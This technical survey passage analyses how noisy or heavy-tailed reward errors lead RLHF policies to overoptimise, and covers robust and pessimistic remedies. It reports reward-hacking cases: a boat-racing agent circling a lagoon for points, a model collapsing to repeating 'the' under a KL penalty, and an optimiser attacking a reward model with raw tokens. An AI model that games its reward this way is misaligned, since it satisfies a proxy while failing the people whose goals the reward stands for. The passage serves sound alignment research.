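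Human comparisons add a further difficulty because each one contains so little information. Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that a person prefers the better of two responses is 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is the difference in their rewards. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes a failure that occurs when the data contain many comparisons of a good response but few of a bad one. If the bad response's reward is lower by 1 and the two are compared only once, the bad response wins 27% of the time. When it wins, a model that gives each response a separate score fits the data best by putting the bad response infinitely far ahead. In practice, limits on the scores keep the gap finite, but the ranking can still be wrong.

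Even with plenty of data about the best action, a policy can do badly by choosing a bad action whose reward is overestimated. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), choosing the action with the highest estimated reward requires enough samples of every action. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives an example in which the data cover nearly optimal responses well but include too few bad ones, so poor reward estimates for the bad responses can mislead the policy. A pessimistic method, which avoids actions with uncertain rewards, can relax the requirement to sample every action.

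Neural networks and other models with shared parameters can learn about one response from ratings of similar ones, so not every response needs its own ratings. But the data must still provide information about every parameter. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under this condition and some assumptions about the reward function, the error in the parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Without the condition, the paper argues, no guarantee is possible even for a linear reward. Suppose the reward depends on speed and rattling, but both clips in every pair rattle equally. Then no number of comparisons can determine how much rattling matters.

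### How much retrained reward models disagree

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same roughly 50,000 human preferences. In each of four sets of test prompts, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred response was above 3, a standard deviation of about 1.7. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a true difference of 1.7 between two responses means that people prefer the better one about 85% of the time. The score differences between preferred and rejected responses also varied across models, so the models didn't differ only by a constant.

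The ten models were not fully independent. Banerjee and Gopalan partly trained one model, froze most of it, and then trained ten separate final layers. All ten also learned from the same human labels. Their disagreement therefore leaves out any error from the shared layers or from mistakes in the labels, so the total error may be larger.

They also trained GPT-2, a small language model, four times against each reward model, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A larger reward model then scored the 40 resulting policies. The policies averaged 0.34, compared with 0.19 for the original model, with a variance of 0.06. If the scores were roughly normal, about 27% of the policies would be worse than the original. So a developer who trained only one policy might well have ended up with a worse model, even though the average score improved.

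### What happens as optimisation continues

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy keeps optimising a fixed reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses using the gold scores, fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to most of the labels, and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score measured performance on the original task.

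One optimisation method was *best-of-n*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to rise. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

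Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain disappears when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak.

The labels had no random error, because the response with the higher gold score always won. The decline must therefore have come from how the proxies generalised from a limited set of comparisons, and perfectly consistent human raters would not have prevented it. More comparisons helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

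They also compared their results with the normal-distribution formula above, which predicts that the gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. The formula can explain why the proxy exaggerates the improvement, but not why performance eventually declines. They expect most of the decline came from responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers are always better in the data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops being useful.

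Zero-mean noise can produce such a decline too if its variance is larger for unusual actions. Suppose the robot with 1,000 odd methods uses best-of-n, drawing n methods from its starting policy and keeping the one with the highest score. A single draw is worth 6.96 on average. Best-of-10 raises this to 6.99, because the tray nearly always scores highest. But a larger sample is more likely to include an odd method with a very lucky rating, so the average falls to 6.2 for best-of-1,000 and about 3.5 for best-of-10,000.

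### Later measurements

Later work found overoptimisation with other kinds of feedback. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading responses. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, although the proxy score had climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

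The curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that, depending on the conditions, performance may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether optimisation favours the responses that the proxy overrates. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise argues that accuracy among the best responses determines performance, and that average accuracy is less informative.

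Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the possible improvement. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ_R. If a policy learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K from the starting policy, its expected improvement is at most

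σ_R √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The two terms in the minimum come from separate limits. A policy that stays within a KL divergence of K can raise a normally distributed reward by at most σ_R√(2K). Also, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others, so the policy can at best pick the best relevant response among those 2M.

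The bound grows very slowly with the amount of data. If p = 1 and K is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in proportion to log(pM). With a smaller K, developers miss some of the possible improvement, and with a larger K they risk overoptimisation.

A test of the prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score that best-of-n reached fitted the predicted √(log M) curve with an R² of 0.992. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, so the exact form is uncertain.

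They then repeated the experiment with random Bradley–Terry labels, which they drew once and kept fixed throughout training. A third of the labels (33.6%) were wrong. The peak still grew roughly as √(log M), although the fit was slightly worse, and they suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. A reward model trained on fixed noisy labels can therefore still be useful if there are many independent labels and optimisation stops in time. Aouad and colleagues found the peak by checking the gold score, which developers working with real human feedback don't have.

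## Does bounded variance limit how bad the outcome can be?

Bounded variance limits the average loss, but the limit grows with the square root of the number of options. A language model can write so many responses that this limit is useless. A few extreme errors can determine what the agent does even when the typical error is small, and a KL penalty may not prevent this.

### The largest error

The previous section showed that the loss from optimising a fixed noisy reward is at most J_ε(π̂) − J_ε(π*), the difference between the errors that the two policies collect. Neither policy can collect an error larger than max|ε| at any step, so

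J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ 2 max|ε| / (1 − γ)

For the robot with the ratings 5, 7 and 3.5, the largest error is 2 and γ is 0.9, so the bound is 40, but the actual loss is 10. The loss comes close to the bound when the rater underrates the best action and overrates a much worse one, both by the largest error.

The noise model limits σ, though, and the bound depends on max|ε|. Suppose there are n combinations of state and action, each with one fixed error. The square of the largest error can't exceed the sum of all the squares, which averages at most nσ². Hence

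E[max|ε|] ≤ σ√n

If the errors have tails like the normal distribution's, the largest positive error averages at most σ√(2 ln n). For n = 10,000, by our arithmetic, this limit is 4.3σ, compared with 100σ under bounded variance alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, cite a more general result that, with such tails, the error of the chosen option averages at most σ√(2I), where I is the information that the choice carries about the errors. The first limit follows because I is at most ln n for a choice among n options.

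Noise that almost reaches σ√n is easy to construct. Suppose the robot has 10,000 methods and σ = 2. The rater picks one method at random, scores it 200 points too high, and scores every other method 0.02 points too low. Every method's error averages to zero over the random pick, with a variance of 4. The robot chooses whichever method got the 200 points, so it chooses at random, even though 9,999 of its 10,000 ratings are almost perfect.

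The same gap appears in the radius needed to contain all the errors with 95% probability. A robust method could use this radius to decide which reward functions to guard against. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance, the chance that an error exceeds t in magnitude is at most σ²/t². For n = 1,000 errors, this gives a radius of 141σ. The usual tail bound for normal noise gives 4.6σ (the exact figure is about 4.1σ).

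Averaging more ratings reduces the noise, but a guarantee based on Chebyshev's inequality requires far more ratings than one that assumes normal noise. Suppose the robot has 1,000 methods, σ is 2 for a single rating, and we want to be 95% sure that the robot loses no more than one point an evening. Then every average must be within 0.5 of the correct value. About 340 ratings of each method are enough if the noise is normal, but Chebyshev's inequality requires 320,000.

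### How a KL penalty can fail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty, which is supposed to keep the agent away from responses with extreme errors, can fail to do so. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Here, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^{ax}·P(X > x) goes to infinity for every a > 0. Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed because its tail shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/x³ for large x. Its variance is 3, so it also satisfies the bounded-variance condition.

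The theorem applies when the scores of responses drawn from the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any target M and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget then has an average score above M.

To prove this, Kwa and colleagues pick a high threshold t. They raise the total probability of the responses that score above t to c/t, where c is a constant, and scale down the rest. Since each of those responses scores more than t, together they add at least about c to the average. The KL cost is at most about

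(c/t) · ln( 1 / P(X > t) )

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t. So for any c, however large, the penalty goes to zero as t increases, while the gain stays at c or more.

We calculated this for the t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and c = 10. The last column gives the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence if the scores were normal with the same variance.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t in the new policy | KL divergence | Gain in average score | Largest gain with normal scores |
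|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.05 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the new policy behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time, so its average original reward hardly changes unless that reward also has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original reward is light-tailed, any gain in it must shrink to zero as the KL divergence does, which leaves error as the only source of the high score.

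The theorem applies to language models because the text so far determines the state, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Changing the probabilities of individual tokens (words or pieces of words) can therefore produce any reweighting of finished texts. The theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of the original reward.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that the score and the KL divergence may well grow together, in which case the original reward might still improve. But the theorem does mean that we can't rely on the KL penalty. The optimal policy from the first section multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, but with heavy-tailed scores the sum of those products is infinite, so no optimal policy exists for any β. A real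 model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its scores have a maximum, but the most extreme scores may still dominate the sum.

To see the effect in training, they gave Pythia 1B, a small language model, a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near 0.5. Early in training, the model wrote reasonable text with slightly too many uses of "the". Later it wrote little besides "the", and the reward exceeded a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, as they acknowledge.

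### When the noise is independent of the original reward

The outcome is much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the original reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if the original reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average original reward grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero.

We can calculate the gain exactly if R and ε are independent and normal under the reference policy, with variances σ_R² and σ². Multiplying the probabilities by exp(F/β) keeps both distributions normal and shifts their means. The mean of R rises by σ_R²/β, the mean of ε rises by σ²/β, and the KL divergence is

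K = (σ_R² + σ²) / (2β²)

Solving for β and substituting gives the gain in the original reward:

σ_R √(2K) · σ_R / √(σ_R² + σ²)

A policy that optimised R directly would gain σ_R√(2K) at the same KL divergence, so the noise multiplies the gain by σ_R/√(σ_R² + σ²). With equal variances, this factor is 0.71. If both standard deviations are 1 and K is 2, the feedback reward rises by 2.83 and the original reward by 1.41, compared with 2 for noiseless feedback. The policy could recover the gain of 2 by doubling its KL divergence. Even if the noise has ten times the standard deviation of the original reward, the policy keeps about a tenth of the gain, and its original reward does not fall below the reference policy's.

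These formulas assume an unlimited number of possible responses. With n equally likely responses, the KL divergence can't exceed ln n, and the approximation fails well before the divergence reaches that limit.

The normal distribution affects only the size of the gain. As long as an optimal policy exists, independence between the noise and the original reward is enough to keep the average original reward from falling below the reference policy's. The optimal policy weights each response's reference probability by exp(R/β) · exp(ε/β). The second factor has the same average for good and bad responses, so only the first changes the distribution of R.

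The same holds for an agent that picks at random among responses scoring above a threshold. A better response needs less luck to pass, so with independent noise it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. How much better than the reference the agent does depends on the tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this kind of selection:

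- With a normal original reward and normal noise, the correlation between the score and the original reward among the selected options goes to zero, but extremely slowly.
- With an original reward between 0 and 1 and exponential noise, the average original reward rises to a plateau and stays there.
- With the same original reward and power-law noise, the average rises, then falls back to its value without any selection.

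By one estimate for the power-law case, if the score and the original reward have a correlation of 0.9, choosing from a group smaller than about the top half can be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* classifies exponential noise as light-tailed, but by our calculation, the penalised objective has no maximum once β is smaller than the scale of the exponential. The theorem about β going to zero therefore needs slightly thinner tails, which Kwa and colleagues do assume in their corresponding theorem about thresholds.

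### When the noise depends on the original reward

Selection can push the original reward below the reference only if the noise is distributed differently for good and bad responses, as in the previous section's example, where a bad action usually scores 1.1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more extreme example. The noise has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the original reward, but its tail follows a power law that is slightly heavier for worse options. As the threshold rises, the options with the heaviest tails make up a growing share of those that pass, and the average original reward of the passing options goes to minus infinity.

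This is consistent with the σ√n limit, because a higher threshold corresponds to choosing from more options, and the limit rises with n. A lower bound on the original reward would also stop the fall, but bounded variance doesn't.

Heavy tails aren't necessary either. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the original reward is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the original reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that the average original reward above the threshold returns to 0 as the threshold rises. We find that it tends to 1, because among the noisy responses, those with an original reward near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. Either way, raising the threshold doesn't increase the average original reward without limit, whereas it would with independent normal noise.

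A small change to the example makes the outcome worse than the reference. Suppose only responses with an original reward between −2 and −1 have noisy scores. By our calculation, the average original reward is 1.6 for responses scoring at least 2, 0.5 for those scoring at least 3, and −1.0 for those scoring at least 4. The reference averages 0. About one response in 1,800 scores above 4, so a few thousand samples are enough for the agent to do worse than the reference, even though every error is normal with mean zero and a variance of at most 4.

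Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when the error and the original reward are correlated. If the two are jointly normal with covariance c, and the original reward has the larger variance, then for a high threshold m the average original reward is approximately

m · (σ_R² + c) / (σ_R² + σ² + 2c)

With c = 0, this matches the previous section's formula for how much of a high score is real. A nonzero c would mean raters systematically overrate or underrate good responses, which the zero-mean condition excludes.

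Their heavy-tailed example also violates that condition, because its errors are always positive and tend to be larger for worse options. In this example, the original reward falls to its lowest possible value, and does so faster when the noise has a lighter tail. So how the errors depend on quality can matter more than how heavy the tails are.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama 2 chat model. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama responses were approximately normal. Starling's scores for the random sequences may have been heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues considered the Llama responses more relevant because no developer starts from a policy that writes random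 tokens.

Sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method developed for attacking language models. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, whereas the gains in the theorem require little KL divergence.

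These tests measured the scores, not the errors, although light-tailed scores do suggest light-tailed errors. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. For n = 10^2000, σ√n is 10^1000 σ, while σ√(2 ln n) is 96σ. Light tails can't fully explain good results in practice, because Gao and colleagues saw performance decline under continued optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that their light-tailed theorem doesn't apply to those results because the errors depend on the original reward.

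Zhang and colleagues likewise report that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also trained a language model to attack a newer Skywork reward model by passing it raw token sequences, which need not make sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavy upper tail. The attacked model's score kept rising, while a second reward model's score for the same answers rose and then fell. So a reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary responses may still have extreme errors that an optimiser can reach.

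### A penalty that suits finite variance

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the *Rényi divergence*, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. For order 2, it equals ln(1 + χ²), where

χ² = Σₐ π(a|s)² / π_ref(a|s) − 1

In the table above, χ² rises from about 9,000 in the first row to 90 million in the last, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. A limit on χ² therefore excludes the policies that make the KL penalty fail.

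It also gives a guarantee that needs only a finite variance. Let s be the root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that moving from the reference to a new policy raises the average error by at most s√χ². If the new policy scores at least as well as the reference under F, its average original reward can therefore be at most s√χ² lower. Zero-mean noise with variance at most σ² keeps s at or below σ on average. A developer who holds χ² to 1 risks an average loss of no more than σ per response, whatever the number of possible responses and however heavy the tails. (This is our derivation. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for all orders above 1, but they assume that the tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, which excludes the t-distribution.)

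The optimal policy is also less sensitive to extreme scores. With a limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2, it multiplies each response's probability by how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives zero probability to responses that score below it. Doubling that excess doubles the weight, whereas with exp(r/β) the same increase in score could multiply the weight by thousands.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and measured performance with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Under the KL penalty, performance rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. All the runs used the same coefficient, β = 1, and the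 Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence for orders above 1, so part of the difference may come from a stricter penalty.

### Combining several ratings

If raters can score the same item many times with independent errors, a better way of combining the scores removes most of the cost of heavy tails. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, analyse several methods that need only a finite variance. One is the *median of means*:

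1. Divide the m ratings of an item into k equal blocks.
2. Average the ratings within each block.
3. Take the median of the k averages.

Each block contains N = m/k ratings, so its average has a variance of at most σ²/N. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average is within 2σ/√N of the correct value at least three quarters of the time. For the median to be further away than that, at least half of the blocks must be. When each block has at most a one-in-four chance of this, the probability that half of them do is at most e^{−k/8}. Setting k = 8 ln(1/δ) makes this probability δ, and the error is then at most

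σ √( 32 ln(1/δ) / m )

A plain average has an error bound of σ/√(mδ). Both bounds shrink like 1/√m, but the plain average's bound becomes much worse when δ is small, and δ has to be small if none of many options may have a large error.

For the robot with 1,000 methods, 80 blocks of 64 ratings are enough to get every estimate within 0.5 with 95% probability. That is 5,120 ratings per method, compared with 320,000 for the plain average under Chebyshev's inequality and 340 for a plain average with normal noise. (These are our figures. The general theorem in *Bandits with heavy tail* has larger constants, because it also covers some distributions with infinite variance.)

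Averaging within blocks before taking the median is essential. The lopsided rater from the first section scores single trips 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, so the median of the raw ratings is 3 while the mean is 4, and more ratings won't change that. *Efficient Algorithms for Generalized Linear Bandits with Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2023) points out the same problem in an earlier method, which averages medians and is therefore biased unless the noise is symmetric.

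*Truncation* instead replaces extreme ratings with zero before averaging. In the version that Bubeck and colleagues analyse, the cutoff for the i-th rating is √(ui/ln(1/δ)), where u is an upper limit on the average squared rating. The cutoff starts low, which prevents one extreme rating from dominating early on, and rises as ratings accumulate, so the bias from discarding real information fades. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate exceeds the correct value by at most 4√(u ln(1/δ)/m), and the same limit applies to underestimates. But the estimate depends on where zero lies on the rating scale. Adding 100 points to every rating could change which option looks best, whereas the median of means would rise by 100 for every option.

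Bubeck and colleagues use these estimates to choose actions. Their algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the action with the highest total, so it keeps testing actions that might still be the best. If an action is worse than the best by Δ, the total loss from trying it over T choices is at most of order σ² ln(T)/Δ. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in general. With redrawn noise and a finite number of actions, the total loss need not grow any faster under heavy-tailed noise than under light-tailed noise.

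*Nearly Optimal Regret for Stochastic Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Payoffs* (2020) extends both methods to rewards that are a linear function of an action's features, and *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) extends them to tasks with many states. The second paper also explains why a standard algorithm fails when it uses plain averages. The required δ shrinks over time, so the margins for uncertainty grow until they are much larger than the differences between rewards, and the agent ends up exploring at random.

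All of these methods need fresh ratings with independent errors, so they cannot repair a reward model after training, when its errors are fixed.

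## What does robust reinforcement learning guarantee about a noisy reward?

Robust reinforcement learning guarantees a minimum return on the original task if the original reward belongs to a set of reward functions that the developer specifies. This guarantee holds even for fixed noise, but the minimum may be far below the starting policy's return.

### The worst reward in a set

An *uncertainty set* U contains every reward function that the developer considers possible. The robust policy maximises its return under the worst of them:

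max over π of [ min over r in U of J_r(π) ]

Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed this kind of theory in 2005, mainly for uncertainty about how the world responds to actions. Here we assume only the reward is uncertain. We write π̂ for the robust policy and call its lowest return under any reward in U its *certified value*. So if R is in U, J_R(π̂) is at least the certified value.

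Zero-mean noise doesn't come with such a set. Normal errors have no upper limit, so any set of limited size might leave out R. What the developer needs is a margin ρ(s,a) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every error is within its margin:

|ε(s,a)| ≤ ρ(s,a) for all s and a at once

The guarantee then holds with the same probability. All the margins must hold at once, because otherwise the selection effect would lead the robot towards methods whose errors exceed their margins. Bounded variance is enough for such margins, but they are much wider than for normal noise, as the previous section showed.

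### Equal and unequal margins

In the simplest uncertainty set, each reward can differ from F by up to ρ(s,a), independently of the others. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards with nonnegative weights, so it is lowest when every state-action pair has its lowest possible reward, F − ρ. The robust problem is therefore an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with F − ρ as the reward.

If ρ is the same everywhere, subtracting it from the reward lowers every policy's return by the same ρ/(1 − γ), so the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one. For example, suppose the robot has one frozen rating per method: 5 for the tray, 7 for stacking and 3.5 for single trips. With normal errors and σ = 2, all three errors are within 4.8 points of zero with 95% probability. Subtracting 4.8 leaves 0.2, 2.2 and −1.3, so the robot still stacks. The certified value of stacking is 22, while its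 true value is 60 and the tray's is 70.

Robustness changes the policy only when some rewards are more uncertain than others. Suppose that a single label has a normal error with σ = 1, and that one action has an average score of 0.9 from 100 labels while another has a score of 1.3 from one label. A normal error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time, so we subtract 1.645/√n from each score. The first action keeps 0.74 and the second drops to −0.35, so the robust policy picks the first. (Each margin holds with 95% probability. For both to hold at once with that probability, the multiplier would have to be about 1.95, which leads to the same choice.)

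### Pessimism and data coverage

This method of subtracting a margin for uncertainty is called *pessimism*. It resembles the correction that Smith and Winkler recommend for the optimizer's curse, but it needs no prior estimate of how good the options are.

Its guarantee takes three steps. If every error is within its margin, then for any comparison policy π,

J_R(π̂) ≥ J_{F−ρ}(π̂) ≥ J_{F−ρ}(π) ≥ J_R(π) − 2J_ρ(π)

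The first inequality holds because F − ρ never exceeds R, and the second because π̂ maximises the return under F − ρ. The third holds because F is at least R − ρ. J_ρ(π) is the expected discounted sum of the margins along the path of π. If π is the best policy π*, the return of π̂ is at most 2J_ρ(π*) below that of π*.

The bound depends only on the margins for actions that the comparison policy takes. Without pessimism, the bound is J_ρ(π̂) + J_ρ(π*), which also includes the margins for the learned policy's actions. A pessimistic learner therefore needs good data only about the actions of one good policy, rather than about every action.

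In the robot example, the tray has 99,000 ratings and each of 1,000 odd methods has one. With σ = 2 and normal errors, margins of 8.1/√n hold for all 1,001 methods at once with 95% probability. Subtracting the margins lowers the best odd method's rating from about 9.5 to 1.4 and leaves the tray at 6.97. The chance that any odd method still beats the tray is less than one in a million. By the bound, the robot's return is within about 0.5 of the 70 it would get by always using the tray. If we assume only a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives margins of 283/√n, and the tray still ranks far ahead, at 6.1.

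However, a pessimistic learner tends to ignore good options that it has little data about. Suppose one odd method is really worth 10 points. The robot won't adopt it after one rating of 10. It needs eight ratings averaging 10 with the normal margins, and about 5,300 with the Chebyshev margins.

### What a penalty on the policy protects against

Assuming that every reward takes its worst value at once is very cautious, because independent errors seldom all point the wrong way. A *ball* limits the errors jointly by requiring the squared errors in each state to add up to at most α². Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that the worst-case return over a ball is the return under F minus a penalty of α‖π‖ at each step, where ‖π‖² is the sum of the squared action probabilities in the current state.

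This penalty is largest for a policy that always takes the same action, so it encourages the agent to vary its actions. For the robot's three frozen ratings, a radius of 5.6 contains the errors with 95% probability. The robust policy then stacks 54% of the time, uses the tray 31% of the time and makes single trips 14% of the time. Its certified value is 2.3 points an evening, but it actually earns 6.03, slightly more than the 6 from always stacking.

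Replacing the search for a worst case with a penalty also saves time. On a 5 × 5 grid, evaluating a policy took Derman and colleagues 0.02 seconds with a penalty and 54.8 seconds with standard robust optimisation. The uncertainty set in this test covered transitions as well as rewards.

The KL penalty corresponds to a different set. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe it exactly. Write Δ(s,a) for the amount by which F overstates the reward. With a penalty of β times the KL divergence, the set consists of all rewards F − Δ for which, in every state,

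Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp( Δ(s,a)/β ) ≤ 1

Under any reward in this set, a policy earns at least its return under F minus its KL penalty.

The condition allows F to overrate some actions only if it underrates others. Suppose the robot's scores are 7, 6 and 4, β is 1 and the reference is the untrained policy. The worst reward in the set lowers the tray's score by 0.75 but raises stacking by 0.25 and single trips by 2.25, so every method is worth 6.25, which is the floor for the robot's average reward. If the rater has instead overrated the tray by 0.75 and scored the other two correctly, the true reward lies outside the set, and the robot's average reward is 6.11, below the floor.

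Zero-mean noise usually puts R outside the set as well, because the exponential curves upwards and exp(ε/β) therefore averages more than 1 over the noise. With many equally likely actions and independent normal errors, the left side of the condition is close to exp(σ²/(2β²)), so R is almost certainly not in the set. By our calculation for a single choice, a weaker guarantee holds if the errors are normal. The penalised objective then exceeds the policy's true average reward by at most σ²/(2β) on average. This bound is 2 points for σ = 2 and β = 1, and a stronger penalty reduces it. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of exp(ε/β) can be infinite and the argument gives no lower bound on the true reward, which fits the failure of the KL penalty that Kwa and colleagues proved.

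The KL penalty also does not depend on how many ratings each action has. If the rated actions are sampled from the reference policy, the margin for an action with reference probability p grows like 1/√p as p shrinks, but the penalty for always taking that action is only β ln(1/p). Reducing p from 1% to 0.01% makes the margin ten times as large but only doubles the penalty.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove a related result for the *entropy bonus*, which rewards an agent for spreading its choices. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, they show that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximising the worst case over a set of rewards that depends on the policy. They also state that the method is not robust for the reward it trains on. Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by using the KL divergence from a uniform policy in place of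 entropy.

The two objectives differ only by a constant, so they have the same optimal policy. But the constant affects whether the objective is a floor on the robot's reward. With β = 1, the entropy bonus adds ln 3 to the untrained robot's average reward of 5.67. The objective is then 6.77, which is more than the robot earns even if every score is correct.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove for a broad class of penalties that the policy with the best penalised return also maximises the unpenalised return under the worst-case reward. This property can be weak, because when the worst-case reward makes every method worth 6.25, as above, every policy is optimal for it.

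### When some of the feedback is arbitrary

Margins are useful only if the errors are limited in size. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) rejected the assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because it fails in all their examples. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game scores highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

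They therefore allow the observed reward in a state to be any function of the true one, and prove that without further assumptions no agent can do well in every case. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any true reward R, there is another world in which the true reward is 1 − R and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent must behave identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half of the largest possible.

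Limiting the number of corrupt states may not help much. Everitt and colleagues construct problems with at most two corrupt states, in which the agent can move anywhere and most states have a reasonably high reward. An agent that maximises the observed reward can lose an average of 1 − 1/N per step in the long run, where N is the number of states that might be corrupt. With N = 100, the loss is 0.99 out of a possible 1. A Bayesian agent that tries to infer the true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot tell from its observations which states are corrupt.

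When a state's reward signal may be corrupt, the agent needs evidence about that state's reward from other states. If at most q states are corrupt and the agent can observe each state's reward from more than 2q different states, a majority vote recovers the true reward. One observation from a state known to be safe also works. If the noise has zero mean and is redrawn for each rating, repeated ratings of the same state are enough.

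Learning from preferences allows more positive results if only a share κ of the data is corrupted. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) treats the single-agent case by learning a reward model with a confidence set, then finding a pessimistic policy over that set. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to several agents in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*. An attacker inspects m comparisons and changes up to κm of them in any way. The remaining comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they contain ordinary random disagreement. The rewards are linear in known features.

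Their method first fits the rewards with a trimmed version of maximum likelihood that can tolerate corrupt comparisons. In the basic version, it then computes the lowest and highest rewards in a confidence set around the fit, and uses them to look for policies from which no agent would gain much by switching alone. They measure the result by the *Nash gap*, the sum of what each agent could still gain by switching alone. With one agent, this is the shortfall from the best policy.

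For n agents, if we leave out factors for the number of features, the length of the task and the quality of coverage, the bounds are of the following order:

| What the data must cover | Bound on the Nash gap |
|---|---|
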